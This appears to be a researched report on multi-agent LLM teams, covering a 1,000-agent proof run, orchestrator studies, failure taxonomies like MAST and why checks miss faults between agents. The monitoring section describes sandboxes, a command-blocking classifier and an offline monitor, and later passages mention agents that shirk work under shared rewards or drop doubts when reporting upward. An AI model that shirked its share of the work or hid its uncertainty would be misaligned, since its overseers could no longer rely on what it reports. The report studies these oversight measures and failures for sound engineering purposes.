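*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents produced another Fermat proof two months after the first, without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One agent, the lead, was told to divide the problem and assign the parts. The other 999, the helpers, were told to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear.

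| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human direction | A lead, a shared database and Git |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |

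A lead that had to read reports from 999 helpers would be a severe bottleneck. The shared database reduced this load by letting helpers claim tasks, share notes and record finished work without going through the lead. Databases can also handle many agents writing at once, which makes it possible to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

The November team started with a lot of help. It received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, and 47 lemmas that agents had already proved in the earlier project. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

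The November agents used a newer model and could skip work that the September agents had to do, since choosing good milestones and definitions is a large part of planning such a proof. The shorter time and lower token use therefore don't show that a lead and a database organise agents better than Prove2Me does. The run does show that a team this large can finish a long project with general-purpose tools if somebody has already divided the problem into sensible stages.

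It also doesn't show that 1,000 agents were better than 100. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. In large teams, a shortage of computing resources can easily be mistaken for a failure of coordination.

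### Monitoring a thousand agents

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not what agents do while writing it. Martin and colleagues therefore combined several safeguards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the Git repository and the database.

A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran and could block harmful ones. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline, so the agents did not have to wait for its approval.

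Anthropic had reasons to use several layers of defence. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that incidents it reported on 30 July showed it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of its test environments. A wrong setting in one sandbox could affect all 1,000 agents if every sandbox is a copy of it, but the classifier and the monitor would still be in place.

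### Does the orchestrator matter more than the workers?

If a team of agents can't use the strongest model in every role, its developer has to decide which roles should get that model. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, using open-weight Qwen3 models of different sizes. An orchestrator delegated to three workers, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The researchers could choose whether the model in each role reasoned before acting.

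The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The team's orchestrator and workers all had 8 billion parameters, and both single agents could reason and use the tools directly:

| | GAIA (questions that need tools) | GPQA (science) | AIME (mathematics) | MuSiQue (multi-step questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, no reasoning | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Team, workers reason | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
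| Team, orchestrator reasons | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| Team, all reason | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 |
| Single agent, 8 billion | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| Single agent, 32 billion | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |

Reasoning by the orchestrator helped far more than reasoning by the workers on three of the four benchmarks. It also added less time, 0.6 seconds per question compared with 6.1 seconds for the workers, because an orchestrator that planned first needed fewer steps.

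When the orchestrator used reasoning, the size of the workers made little difference. On GAIA, teams with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 per cent. When the orchestrator did not use reasoning, they scored 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3 per cent, so using the smallest workers lowered the score.

Żywot and colleagues conclude that a team's performance depends mainly on the capacity of its orchestrator. Their results support this for the orchestrator's ability to reason, but not for its size. When all agents could reason, a team of 8-billion-parameter workers scored 24.8 per cent on GAIA with an orchestrator of the same size and 21.2 per cent with one four times as large.

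Another possible reason the workers' size made so little difference is that the orchestrator solved more of each problem itself, leaving the workers little chance to affect the result. With reasoning switched on, it averaged 1.1 tool calls per question instead of 2.7. This explanation would fit the large gains on science and mathematics questions, many of which need no tools. The workers' ability should matter more in a programming team, where they write most of the code.

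Part of the team's advantage over the single agent of the same size comes from keeping a structured summary of its progress, which a single agent could do too. The single agent instead reread its whole history at every step and used up to twice as many tokens.

Cursor's experiment tested the same question with stronger models and gave the workers far more to do. They used at least 69 per cent of the tokens in every run. When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the new swarm cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both swarms eventually passed the whole test. Detailed plans from a strong model apparently let cheaper workers do the rest of the work.

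However, the whole run cost substantially more with Fable 5, the more capable planner, than with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote a much shorter plan and cost slightly less as the planner despite its higher price per token, but its workers used several times as many tokens. Its plan may have left more for the workers to figure out, though with one run each the difference could also be chance.

Cursor's results show that cheaper workers can be good enough, but not how strong the planner has to be, because Cursor did not try a cheap planner with strong workers. *SwarmResearch* (2026) offers a little evidence on this. Its orchestrator only had to choose which earlier solution a worker should try to improve, but the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even with that. The researchers therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator and MiniMax-M2.5 as the worker.

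### Training agents to work together

Cursor's remedies and Prove2Me leave the models unchanged. A developer can also train a model for teamwork with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that training agents to work together will replace hand-written roles and instructions. People once added "let's think step by step" to their prompts, until training made models reason without it. Epoch AI expects the same to happen to prompts that specify how many agents to start and what each should do. An agent that has seen the task is better placed to make these choices than a developer who has to make them in advance.

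*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the methods available by May 2026. The clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 subagents; its successor, K2.6, can direct 300. Moonshot reported both figures, which describe maximum team size and don't measure any reduction in process loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models to coordinate.

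The main difficulty is deciding which agent deserves the reward. If the tennis program fails, a simple method penalises the lead and all three workers equally, including those that did their jobs well. Shared rewards can also produce lazy agents.

*E³-Orch* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training only the orchestrator. Training compares different decisions from the same point in a task, rewards good results and plans that the workers can carry out, and penalises high costs. Because the workers aren't trained, they can't learn to do less of the work, but they also can't learn to report the information the orchestrator needs.

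Training may also allow smaller orchestrators. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained one first on examples that included recovering from errors, then with reinforcement learning. It reports strong results, including with workers not used in the orchestrator's training. Training small agents to communicate can also be inexpensive. An example in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) takes about five hours and costs roughly $50.

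For now, the evidence for better tools is stronger. Cursor changed how its models worked together without changing the models themselves, and conflicts fell sharply. Developers can also add tools to models they didn't train, and they can inspect a rule in software more easily than a learned behaviour in a model's weights.

Prompts are more fragile than tools because they may have to change with every model. Cursor planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol in its experiment, but the model was so sensitive to the literal wording of the instructions that it fell into runaway spirals. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. A model trained for teamwork might depend less on the exact wording of its prompts.

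Software can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. It can block a merge or stop two agents from claiming the same task, but it can't easily tell that the storage worker should have mentioned that the old records list courts by name. Training could in principle teach agents to notice what their colleagues need to know, but doing so directly would require rewarding each message according to how much it helped. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only two assign any training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimates how the team would have done without a given message. Zhang found no method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

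## What do catalogues of multi-agent failures show, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers compile a catalogue of multi-agent failures by reading the traces of many runs and counting the faults they find. Controlled experiments measure how much teams lose on tasks researchers design, while a catalogue can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. However, the counts are easy to misread.

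### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which many later catalogues use as a reference point. Six experts examined 150 traces from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent repairs code, and AG2 is a general framework, used here to solve mathematics problems. The researchers built the fifth system for AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps.

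The experts started without a list of faults. They described whatever went wrong in a trace, compared it with their earlier notes, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of fault. Each expert spent a little over 20 hours on this. If they divided the traces equally, they had about 50 minutes for each trace of 15,000 lines or more, so they can't have read every line closely.

Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the categories consistently. They labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, then repeated this with two more sets of five. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

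κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of decisions on which annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark a fault as present in 10 per cent of traces. Even if they choose those traces at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

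Cemri and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper that kappa was 0.24 for the first set of traces, 0.92 for the second and 0.84 for the third. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two, so it is based on ten traces. In a later round, with two systems that had not been used to develop the categories, kappa was 0.79. The later values are high, but they show only that people who had refined the definitions together applied them in the same way. Annotators can agree that an agent repeated a step without knowing whether the repetition did any harm.

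OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a test on ten traces, it matched the human annotators on 94 per cent of decisions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77 because most faults are absent from most traces. The model missed 23 per cent of the faults the annotators had marked, and 17 per cent of the faults it reported were ones they had not marked.

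### The fourteen modes

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
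| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. A run can have several labels.

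In an example from the first group, a user asked ChatDev for a word-guessing game without a fixed list of words, but ChatDev wrote one with a fixed list. In an example from the second, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the supervisor's logins kept failing. In an example from the third, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but had not been checked against the rules of chess.

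### The repairs

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on each of two systems. For ChatDev, they first rewrote the role prompts so that only a superior could end a conversation and testers had to look for edge cases. They then changed the workflow so that the agents kept revising the program until the one playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with every review.

| Tasks solved | Original | New prompts | New workflow |
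|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 mathematics problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, the same problems | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The 15.6-point gain that the paper emphasises comes from five extra programs out of 32. The new prompts produced three extra. Cemri and colleagues attribute those three to giving the chief executive the final say, but they had rewritten the prompts of all five roles, so any of the other changes could explain them. They also ran AG2 six times in each configuration. The new prompt helped with both models, but the new workflow made a significant difference only with GPT-4o. They conclude that such repairs help but are not enough.

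### What changed between versions

The categories took some time to settle. A workshop version by Pan, Cemri and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, listed 18 modes in four groups. The first full version, from March 2025, had 14 modes in three groups, like the final version from October:

| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Specification and system design, 37% | System design issues, 44% |
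| Second group | Inter-agent misalignment, 31% | Inter-agent misalignment, 32% |
| Third group | Task verification and termination, 31% | Task verification, 24% |
| Traces counted | 151 from five systems | 1,642 from seven systems |
| Range of failure rates | 15.2–86.7% | 41–86.7% |

Verification's share of failures fell by a quarter because the researchers added traces from a different mix of systems and models, not because developers had fixed anything. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supply 1,357 of the 1,642 traces in the final collection, so its shares mostly describe those three.

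The systems fail in very different ways. When ChatDev and MetaGPT ran the model Qwen2.5-Coder on the same 100 programming tasks, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT in 3. MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs and ChatDev in 1, so an average of their failure rates would describe neither system. Cemri and colleagues similarly warn that no single remedy will suit every system.

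### Debates that end with the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more specialised catalogue. It is based on 3,211 of 7,300 debates between agents, those that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed debate and proposed three to eight tags supported by evidence from the trace. The researchers used software and further model calls to merge the tags and sort them into six groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. To test coverage, three people described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates before seeing the taxonomy. The taxonomy had a specific label for 93.4 per cent of the errors they described. This is better evidence than MAST's that the list covers what an outsider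 would notice, because MAST's annotators helped to shape the categories they tested.

Individual reasoning errors were most common in the first round. After agents read one another's answers, they more often agreed too early, and in later rounds they failed to correct the mistake. In 13.5 per cent of the debates analysed, a minority of agents had the right answer but failed to change the group's answer, and in 5.8 per cent they succeeded. On questions about ethics, the figures were 28.8 and 1.9 per cent.

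Recovery failures appeared in 94.9 per cent of failed debates. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct its mistake. The catalogue also covers only debates, and Pitre and colleagues say that teams that write software or coordinate through shared files may fail in other ways.

### Failures that raise no error

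Many faults don't cause an error message. The tennis program that rejects every booking longer than two minutes runs without any complaint from the computer. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a team that had worked for weeks until one agent failed to pass on important context. The task finished with slightly worse output, and the operator noticed only three cycles later, after the error had spread. Liu sorts such failures into five types:

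| Type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Channel fracture | Information degrades as agents pass it on | 31.2% |
| Cognitive framework lag | Agents stop following rules set in earlier sessions | 22.8% |
| Data consistency decay | Records drift away from the actual state | 18.4% |
| Knowledge fragmentation | Information from different sessions doesn't fit together | 15.7% |
| Behaviour routing deficiency | Tasks go to unsuitable agents | 11.9% |

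In one series of trials, data were fully consistent after one step, 74.1 per cent consistent after three and 23.5 per cent consistent after ten. Each additional step preserved about 85 per cent of the remaining consistency, the same pattern as in Williamson's model of hierarchies. Agents followed established rules 94 per cent of the time in their first ten sessions but 61 per cent after about 180 sessions.

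The measurements don't support Liu's conclusion that silent failures are inevitable in any system that relies on language without strict external controls. In Zeng's relay experiment, a strong model lost almost nothing, so the rate of loss depends on the model and the task. Liu, who works for a technology company and proposes a control system as the remedy, also has a reason to present the problem as unavoidable.

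Liu also argues that MAST describes faults in a system's design, while silent failures occur in correctly built systems. But several of MAST's modes, such as withholding information, occur during a run and need not raise an error. In one of MAST's examples, an agent calculated a missing quiz score by dividing by ten quizzes instead of nine. It reported 130, though the other scores ranged from 40 to 100, and no agent objected.

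The claim that five types can explain every failure in every earlier catalogue is doubtful too. Liu names five layers at which failures arise, including coordination and verification, but assigns no type to either. When a reviewer approves a faulty program, therefore, the failure does not clearly fit any of the five types.

### Sorting by structure, stage or cause

The same event can get a different label in each catalogue. Suppose the storage worker on the tennis program switches from hours to minutes without telling anyone. In MAST, this would probably count as withheld information in the execution stage, which falls between planning and final checks. Liu would probably call it a channel fracture, a label meant to describe the mechanism. Pitre and colleagues label an event by its role in the discussion, so the same change of answer can count as a consensus failure in one debate and a recovery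 failure in another.

A developer can also try to predict failures from a team's structure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) took this approach with teams that made forecasts. In one team, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in a fixed sequence, and later ones produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The paper suggests that developers could predict the first kind of failure wherever all agents talk to one another, and the second wherever each stage accepts the previous stage's output without checking it. Such predictions would be useful because they require no failed runs, but a few illustrative cases can't establish how often they hold.

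A third team settled on a compromise forecast, a failure that did not fit any single MAST mode. The paper puts it closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents losing a shared understanding of the target. In MAST's final version, however, mode 2.4 is withholding information, so two studies that report the same mode number may be counting different failures.

A catalogue's contents also depend on where its compilers look. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used problems that developers had reported. Orchestration and execution accounted for 22.0 per cent of them, and memory and state for 14.7 per cent. A catalogue built from reports tends to miss faults that nobody notices or can describe. Of the 128 unsolved problems, 27 involved faults that were hard to reproduce.

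Other failures have no clear place in MAST. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model had to list new team members in a strict format. When the model got the format wrong, the system produced no final answer. Such errors made up 22 to 57 per cent of incorrect outputs, depending on the benchmark. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, but they found similar errors in other systems. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines what happens when the platform hosting an agent restarts or replaces it. An agent that makes no mistakes can still fail if the restart breaks something its framework relies on. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that one framework failed because a disk was full.

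### How much of this is process loss?

MAST's groups don't correspond to Steiner's coordination and motivation losses. Sorting the 14 modes by what each requires gives a different picture:

| What the fault involves | MAST modes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| At least one other agent | Disobeying a role, not asking, withholding, ignoring input | 11% |
| One agent making a mistake | Disobeying the task, drifting, acting against reasoning | 32% |
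| Extra work | Repeating steps, not recognising when to stop | 28% |
| Poor checking or stopping too early | All three verification modes | 24% |
| Lost context | Losing history, restarting the conversation | 5% |

Only the first row clearly describes coordination loss. The most common failure mode in the inter-agent group, acting against one's own reasoning, can occur with only one agent, and so can drifting from the task. A single agent could have made the mistake in one example, where the question asked how many people had attended a concert according to a visitor named Courtney. The text gave the answer as 48, but an agent calculated how far she had overestimated and answered 8.

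The real figure could be higher than 11 per cent, however, because some mistakes that look individual may begin as coordination losses. For example, an agent may disobey the task because its orchestrator left out a requirement. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same tasks to a single agent and label its traces in the same way. MAST has no such comparison, so researchers can't tell from its counts how much of the failure comes from teamwork.

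Repeated steps fit best under coordination overhead, because they waste tokens but may not harm the result. MAST has no failure mode for motivation loss. An agent that skips a check may be leaving it to another agent or may not know how to do it, and both look the same in a trace. A sham group, in which an agent works alone but is told it has teammates, could distinguish them. MAST has no mode for integration loss either. If two parts work separately but not together, MAST can record only that no agent checked, or that one agent withheld information or ignored another's input.

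In the quiz score example, the agent miscounted, but MAST labels the failure as incomplete verification. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that models' own limits cause some failures, and say they deliberately looked for patterns that better design could fix. That focus is sensible for a guide to fixing systems, but it weakens their conclusion that many failures come from organisation and coordination rather than from individual agents, because the taxonomy has no category for an agent that is simply wrong.

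### Does a frequent fault cause failure?

Researchers can't tell from failed runs alone whether a behaviour affects the result. Suppose half of 100 runs fail. Agents repeat steps in 45 of the failed runs and 45 of the successful ones, and they withhold information in 5 failed runs and no successful ones. Repetition is nine times as common as withholding in the failed runs, but it makes no difference to the result, whereas preventing the withholding might rescue five runs.

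Pitre and colleagues provide the missing comparison. They labelled 500 successful debates with a model that did not know the outcome, and 91.2 per cent contained at least one error. The table compares the two groups after adjusting for the mix of questions:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
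| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, so the main difference appears to be whether agents corrected them. That difference may be exaggerated, though, because the description mentions blind labelling only for the successful debates. If the failed ones kept their original labels, the model that proposed those labels had been asked to find the causes of a failure.

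Changing one part of a system at a time gives better evidence about causes. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents, the failure rate on questions that require several facts fell from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. This helped more than any other change they tested, even though errors with tools or evidence were no more common in failed debates than in successful ones. Increasing teams from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did adding a hierarchy or explicit roles.

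Cemri and colleagues also checked whether MAST's modes occur in successful runs. Their percentages imply 22 successful and 38 failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT:

| Mode | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 4 of 22 (18%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Disobeying the task | 6 of 22 (27%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Incorrect checks | 4 of 22 (18%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Not recognising when to stop | 0 of 22 | 4 of 38 (11%) |
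| Withholding information | 0 of 22 | 2 of 38 (5%) |

Repeating steps, the most common failure mode in the collection, was almost as frequent in successful runs as in failed ones. On average, successful runs had about 1.0 labels and failed runs 1.3. Cemri and colleagues conclude that some faults are more often fatal than others, and single out the last two rows as critical, but the numbers are too small to support this. If four of these 60 runs contained a fault unrelated to failure, there would still be a 15 per cent chance that all four had failed. For two runs, the chance is 40 per cent.

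The repairs to AG2 also show that a system with fewer counted faults does not always solve more problems. Cemri and colleagues report that the new workflow reduced the counted faults more than the new prompt did. With GPT-4, however, AG2 solved 85.5 per cent of the problems with the new workflow and 89.75 per cent with the new prompt.

Rare labels can be just as misleading. Withheld information makes up less than 1 per cent of MAST's labels, although it was the main problem for most groups in the hidden-profile experiments, perhaps partly because many of MAST's systems were solving problems that every agent could see in full. Annotators also can't easily notice a fact that an agent never mentioned. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for only 1.9 per cent of MAST's labels, but it was a leading cause of failure among Khatua and colleagues' pairs of coding agents. Finding the decisive fault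 in a particular run requires failure attribution methods, because counts of failure modes don't identify it.

### Where "41 to 87 per cent" comes from

MAST's failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent are for open-source research systems on benchmarks. Articles about agents often present the range as the share of multi-agent systems that fail in production. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) attributes it to "production data", and the website Tech for Dev also gives it as the failure rate in production.

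The upper figure, 86.7 per cent, is the failure rate on AppWorld, where 26 of 30 runs failed. Cemri and colleagues built the system used in those runs by adapting a single agent, and it was never a commercial product.

The final version gives 41 per cent as the minimum failure rate, but the March version reported lower rates, with AG2 failing on 15.2 per cent of mathematics problems and MetaGPT on 34 per cent of programming tasks. The final version's section on repairs still reports that AG2 solved about 85 per cent of the problems from the same mathematics benchmark. Each system was tested on different tasks, and Cemri and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable. The range from 15 to 87 per cent mostly reflects how hard the tasks were for each system.

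Pan (2025), in *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)*, a blog post by a software engineer, correctly describes the figures as benchmark results. But in the sentence before them, Pan writes that most systems in production fail within weeks, so a hurried reader could easily make the mistake of applying the figures to production systems.

The post also attributes about 79 per cent of failures to specification and coordination, a figure that Tech for Dev repeats. Liu quotes shares of 41.8 and 36.9 per cent for MAST's first two groups. These add up to about 79 per cent but match neither the March version nor the final one, in which the two groups make up 77 per cent of labels. Some of those labels come from successful runs or describe mistakes by individual agents, so neither figure is the share of failures that coordination causes.

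Academic papers also contain errors about MAST. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a way to make agents reliable enough for businesses, wrongly lists CrewAI among the systems in the collection.

Failure rates in production are hard to find. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2025) noted that little data existed on failures in deployed systems, partly because companies fear for their reputation. Cemri and colleagues had a similar problem with Manus, a commercial agent that succeeded on 60 per cent of their programming tasks. They had to leave it out of their analysis because they had no access to its traces.

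### Do the counts apply to newer models?

MAST's traces come from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama 7B, which far stronger ones have since replaced. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to remove the failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. Their own data allow a partial test, since they ran two open-weight models in two systems, with 100 runs of each combination:

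| Total labels in 100 runs | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 801 | 580 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 293 | 213 |

Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one reduced the number of failure labels by 63 per cent in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT reduced it by about 27 per cent with either model. The model therefore mattered more than the system's design in this comparison, though the gap between the two models was unusually large.

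Some faults persisted with the stronger model. ChatDev repeated steps in 97 runs with the weaker model and 96 with the stronger one, which suggests a problem in its workflow. With the same change of model, the number of MetaGPT runs in which agents failed to recognise when to stop fell from 76 to 3. A better model can therefore change which faults are most common as well as how many there are.

Developers can count failures themselves instead of relying on the counts from 2025. Cemri and colleagues released their annotator as a Python package, and labelling a trace cost them about $1.80 on average. If developers also labelled successful runs and runs by a single agent, they would see which faults accompany failure and which appear only in the team.

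## How do losses between agents escape the checks meant to catch them?

Developers usually check a team's work in pieces. They test each component, have a reviewer agent read each change, monitor each agent's actions, and read the lead's final report. A fault that lies between two agents can get past all four checks. The mix-up between hours and minutes in the tennis program is an example:

| Check | What it covers | Why it finds nothing |
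|---|---|---|
| Component tests | One worker's code | The storage code saves 90 as 90, and the rule accepts 1 and rejects 3 |
| Reviewer agent | One change and its brief | Rejecting lengths above 2 matches a brief that allows two hours |
| Monitor | One agent's commands and edits | Both workers edit only the files they should |
| Person | The lead's final report | The lead correctly reports that both parts are finished and tested |

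Each check works as intended, but the merged program rejects nearly every booking. No worker is assigned the whole program, so someone else has to think of testing it.

### Ten parts and 45 interfaces

Suppose a program has ten parts, each sound with probability 0.99, and every part has to fit with every other. Ten parts form 45 pairs, so there are 45 interfaces. Suppose each interface is sound with probability 0.98. If all faults are independent, the program works with probability

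0.99¹⁰ × 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 0.36

Suppose the component tests find every faulty part and never raise a false alarm. In 100 runs, they find a fault in about 10. The other 90 runs pass every test, but only 36 of them produce a working program. The tests therefore miss 54 of the 64 failures, and a developer who sees 90 per cent of runs pass the tests has no reason to suspect that most of the programs don't work.

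Small changes to the example have very different effects:

| Change | All parts sound | Program works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 36% |
| Every part is perfect | 100% | 40% |
| Each interface is sound with probability 0.99 | 90% | 58% |
| Only 9 pairs of parts have to fit together | 90% | 75% |
| Interface faults occur together | 90% | 82% |

Perfecting the parts barely helps, whereas halving the faults at interfaces or removing most of the interfaces helps a lot.

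In the last row, interface faults are no longer independent. Each part has a 1 per cent chance of relying on a wrong assumption, such as the wrong unit of time, and a wrong assumption breaks all nine of the part's interfaces. Any one interface still works about 98 per cent of the time, but the faults are concentrated in fewer runs, so perfect component tests miss just under half of the failures instead of 85 per cent. The probabilities are invented, so the example shows how component tests can mislead a developer but not how often they do.

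### Mistakes that later agents inherit

An agent's own tests can also miss faults in code that it inherits or changes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this with 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request went to an agent in a fresh conversation, starting from the code the previous agent had left. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results. The agents worked one after another rather than as a team, but each relied on a predecessor's work and could not ask about it.

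Ten models completed an average of 95 per cent of requests taken one at a time, but only 51 per cent of chains of requests. Chains would fail more often than single requests even if mistakes didn't spread. If each of 20 requests independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all 20 succeed only 36 per cent of the time. The models did better than that because later work sometimes repaired earlier mistakes.

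Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when their own earlier code contained an undetected mistake than when they handled the same requests starting from the human developers' code. When their earlier code had passed the hidden tests, they did only about 1 point worse than on human code. The harm therefore came from the missed mistakes, not from building on code written by an agent.

For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of a miss was that the agent broke something it had not been asked to change. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a miss, and only 14 to 33 per cent of the hidden tests that failed ever passed again.

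An external check recovered part of the loss. Agents completed 59 per cent of chains, up from 51, when they were told that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the code. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending such messages directly to subagents, so that the messages don't stop at the lead agent, but did not test this with a team.

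### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a reviewer agent helps only if the reviewer notices mistakes the author missed. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seven lenient models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct code. The wrong code came from agents that had already submitted it as finished, so it probably contained few obvious mistakes, and reviewers may do better on ordinary drafts.

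A reviewing agent may miss errors because it makes the same mistakes as the agent whose work it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are like two samples from one source, because they share training data and design. A second check then finds little that the first one missed.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews of 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7 per cent. Of the errors that at least one reviewer found, both found 52 per cent when both were Claude, compared with 37 to 46 per cent when the models differed.

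But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, and a small outside model did no better than Claude. The gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different model. The study is also small, and the records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output.

Using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Song cites an analysis by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give 33 per cent if there were three equally likely wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

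For catching integration faults, a reviewer's access to information may matter more than its underlying model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that without an outside specification, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A reviewer that reads only the rules worker's code has no evidence that lengths are now in minutes, even if its training was very different from the worker's. It needs to see the storage worker's change or a specification that states the unit.

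### Doubts that disappear in summaries

In Williamson's model of hierarchies, instructions lose detail as they are passed down. Doubts can also disappear when agents report upward. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent may weigh several possibilities but pass on only the most likely one because the handoff has room for a single answer. The next agent then treats that answer as settled.

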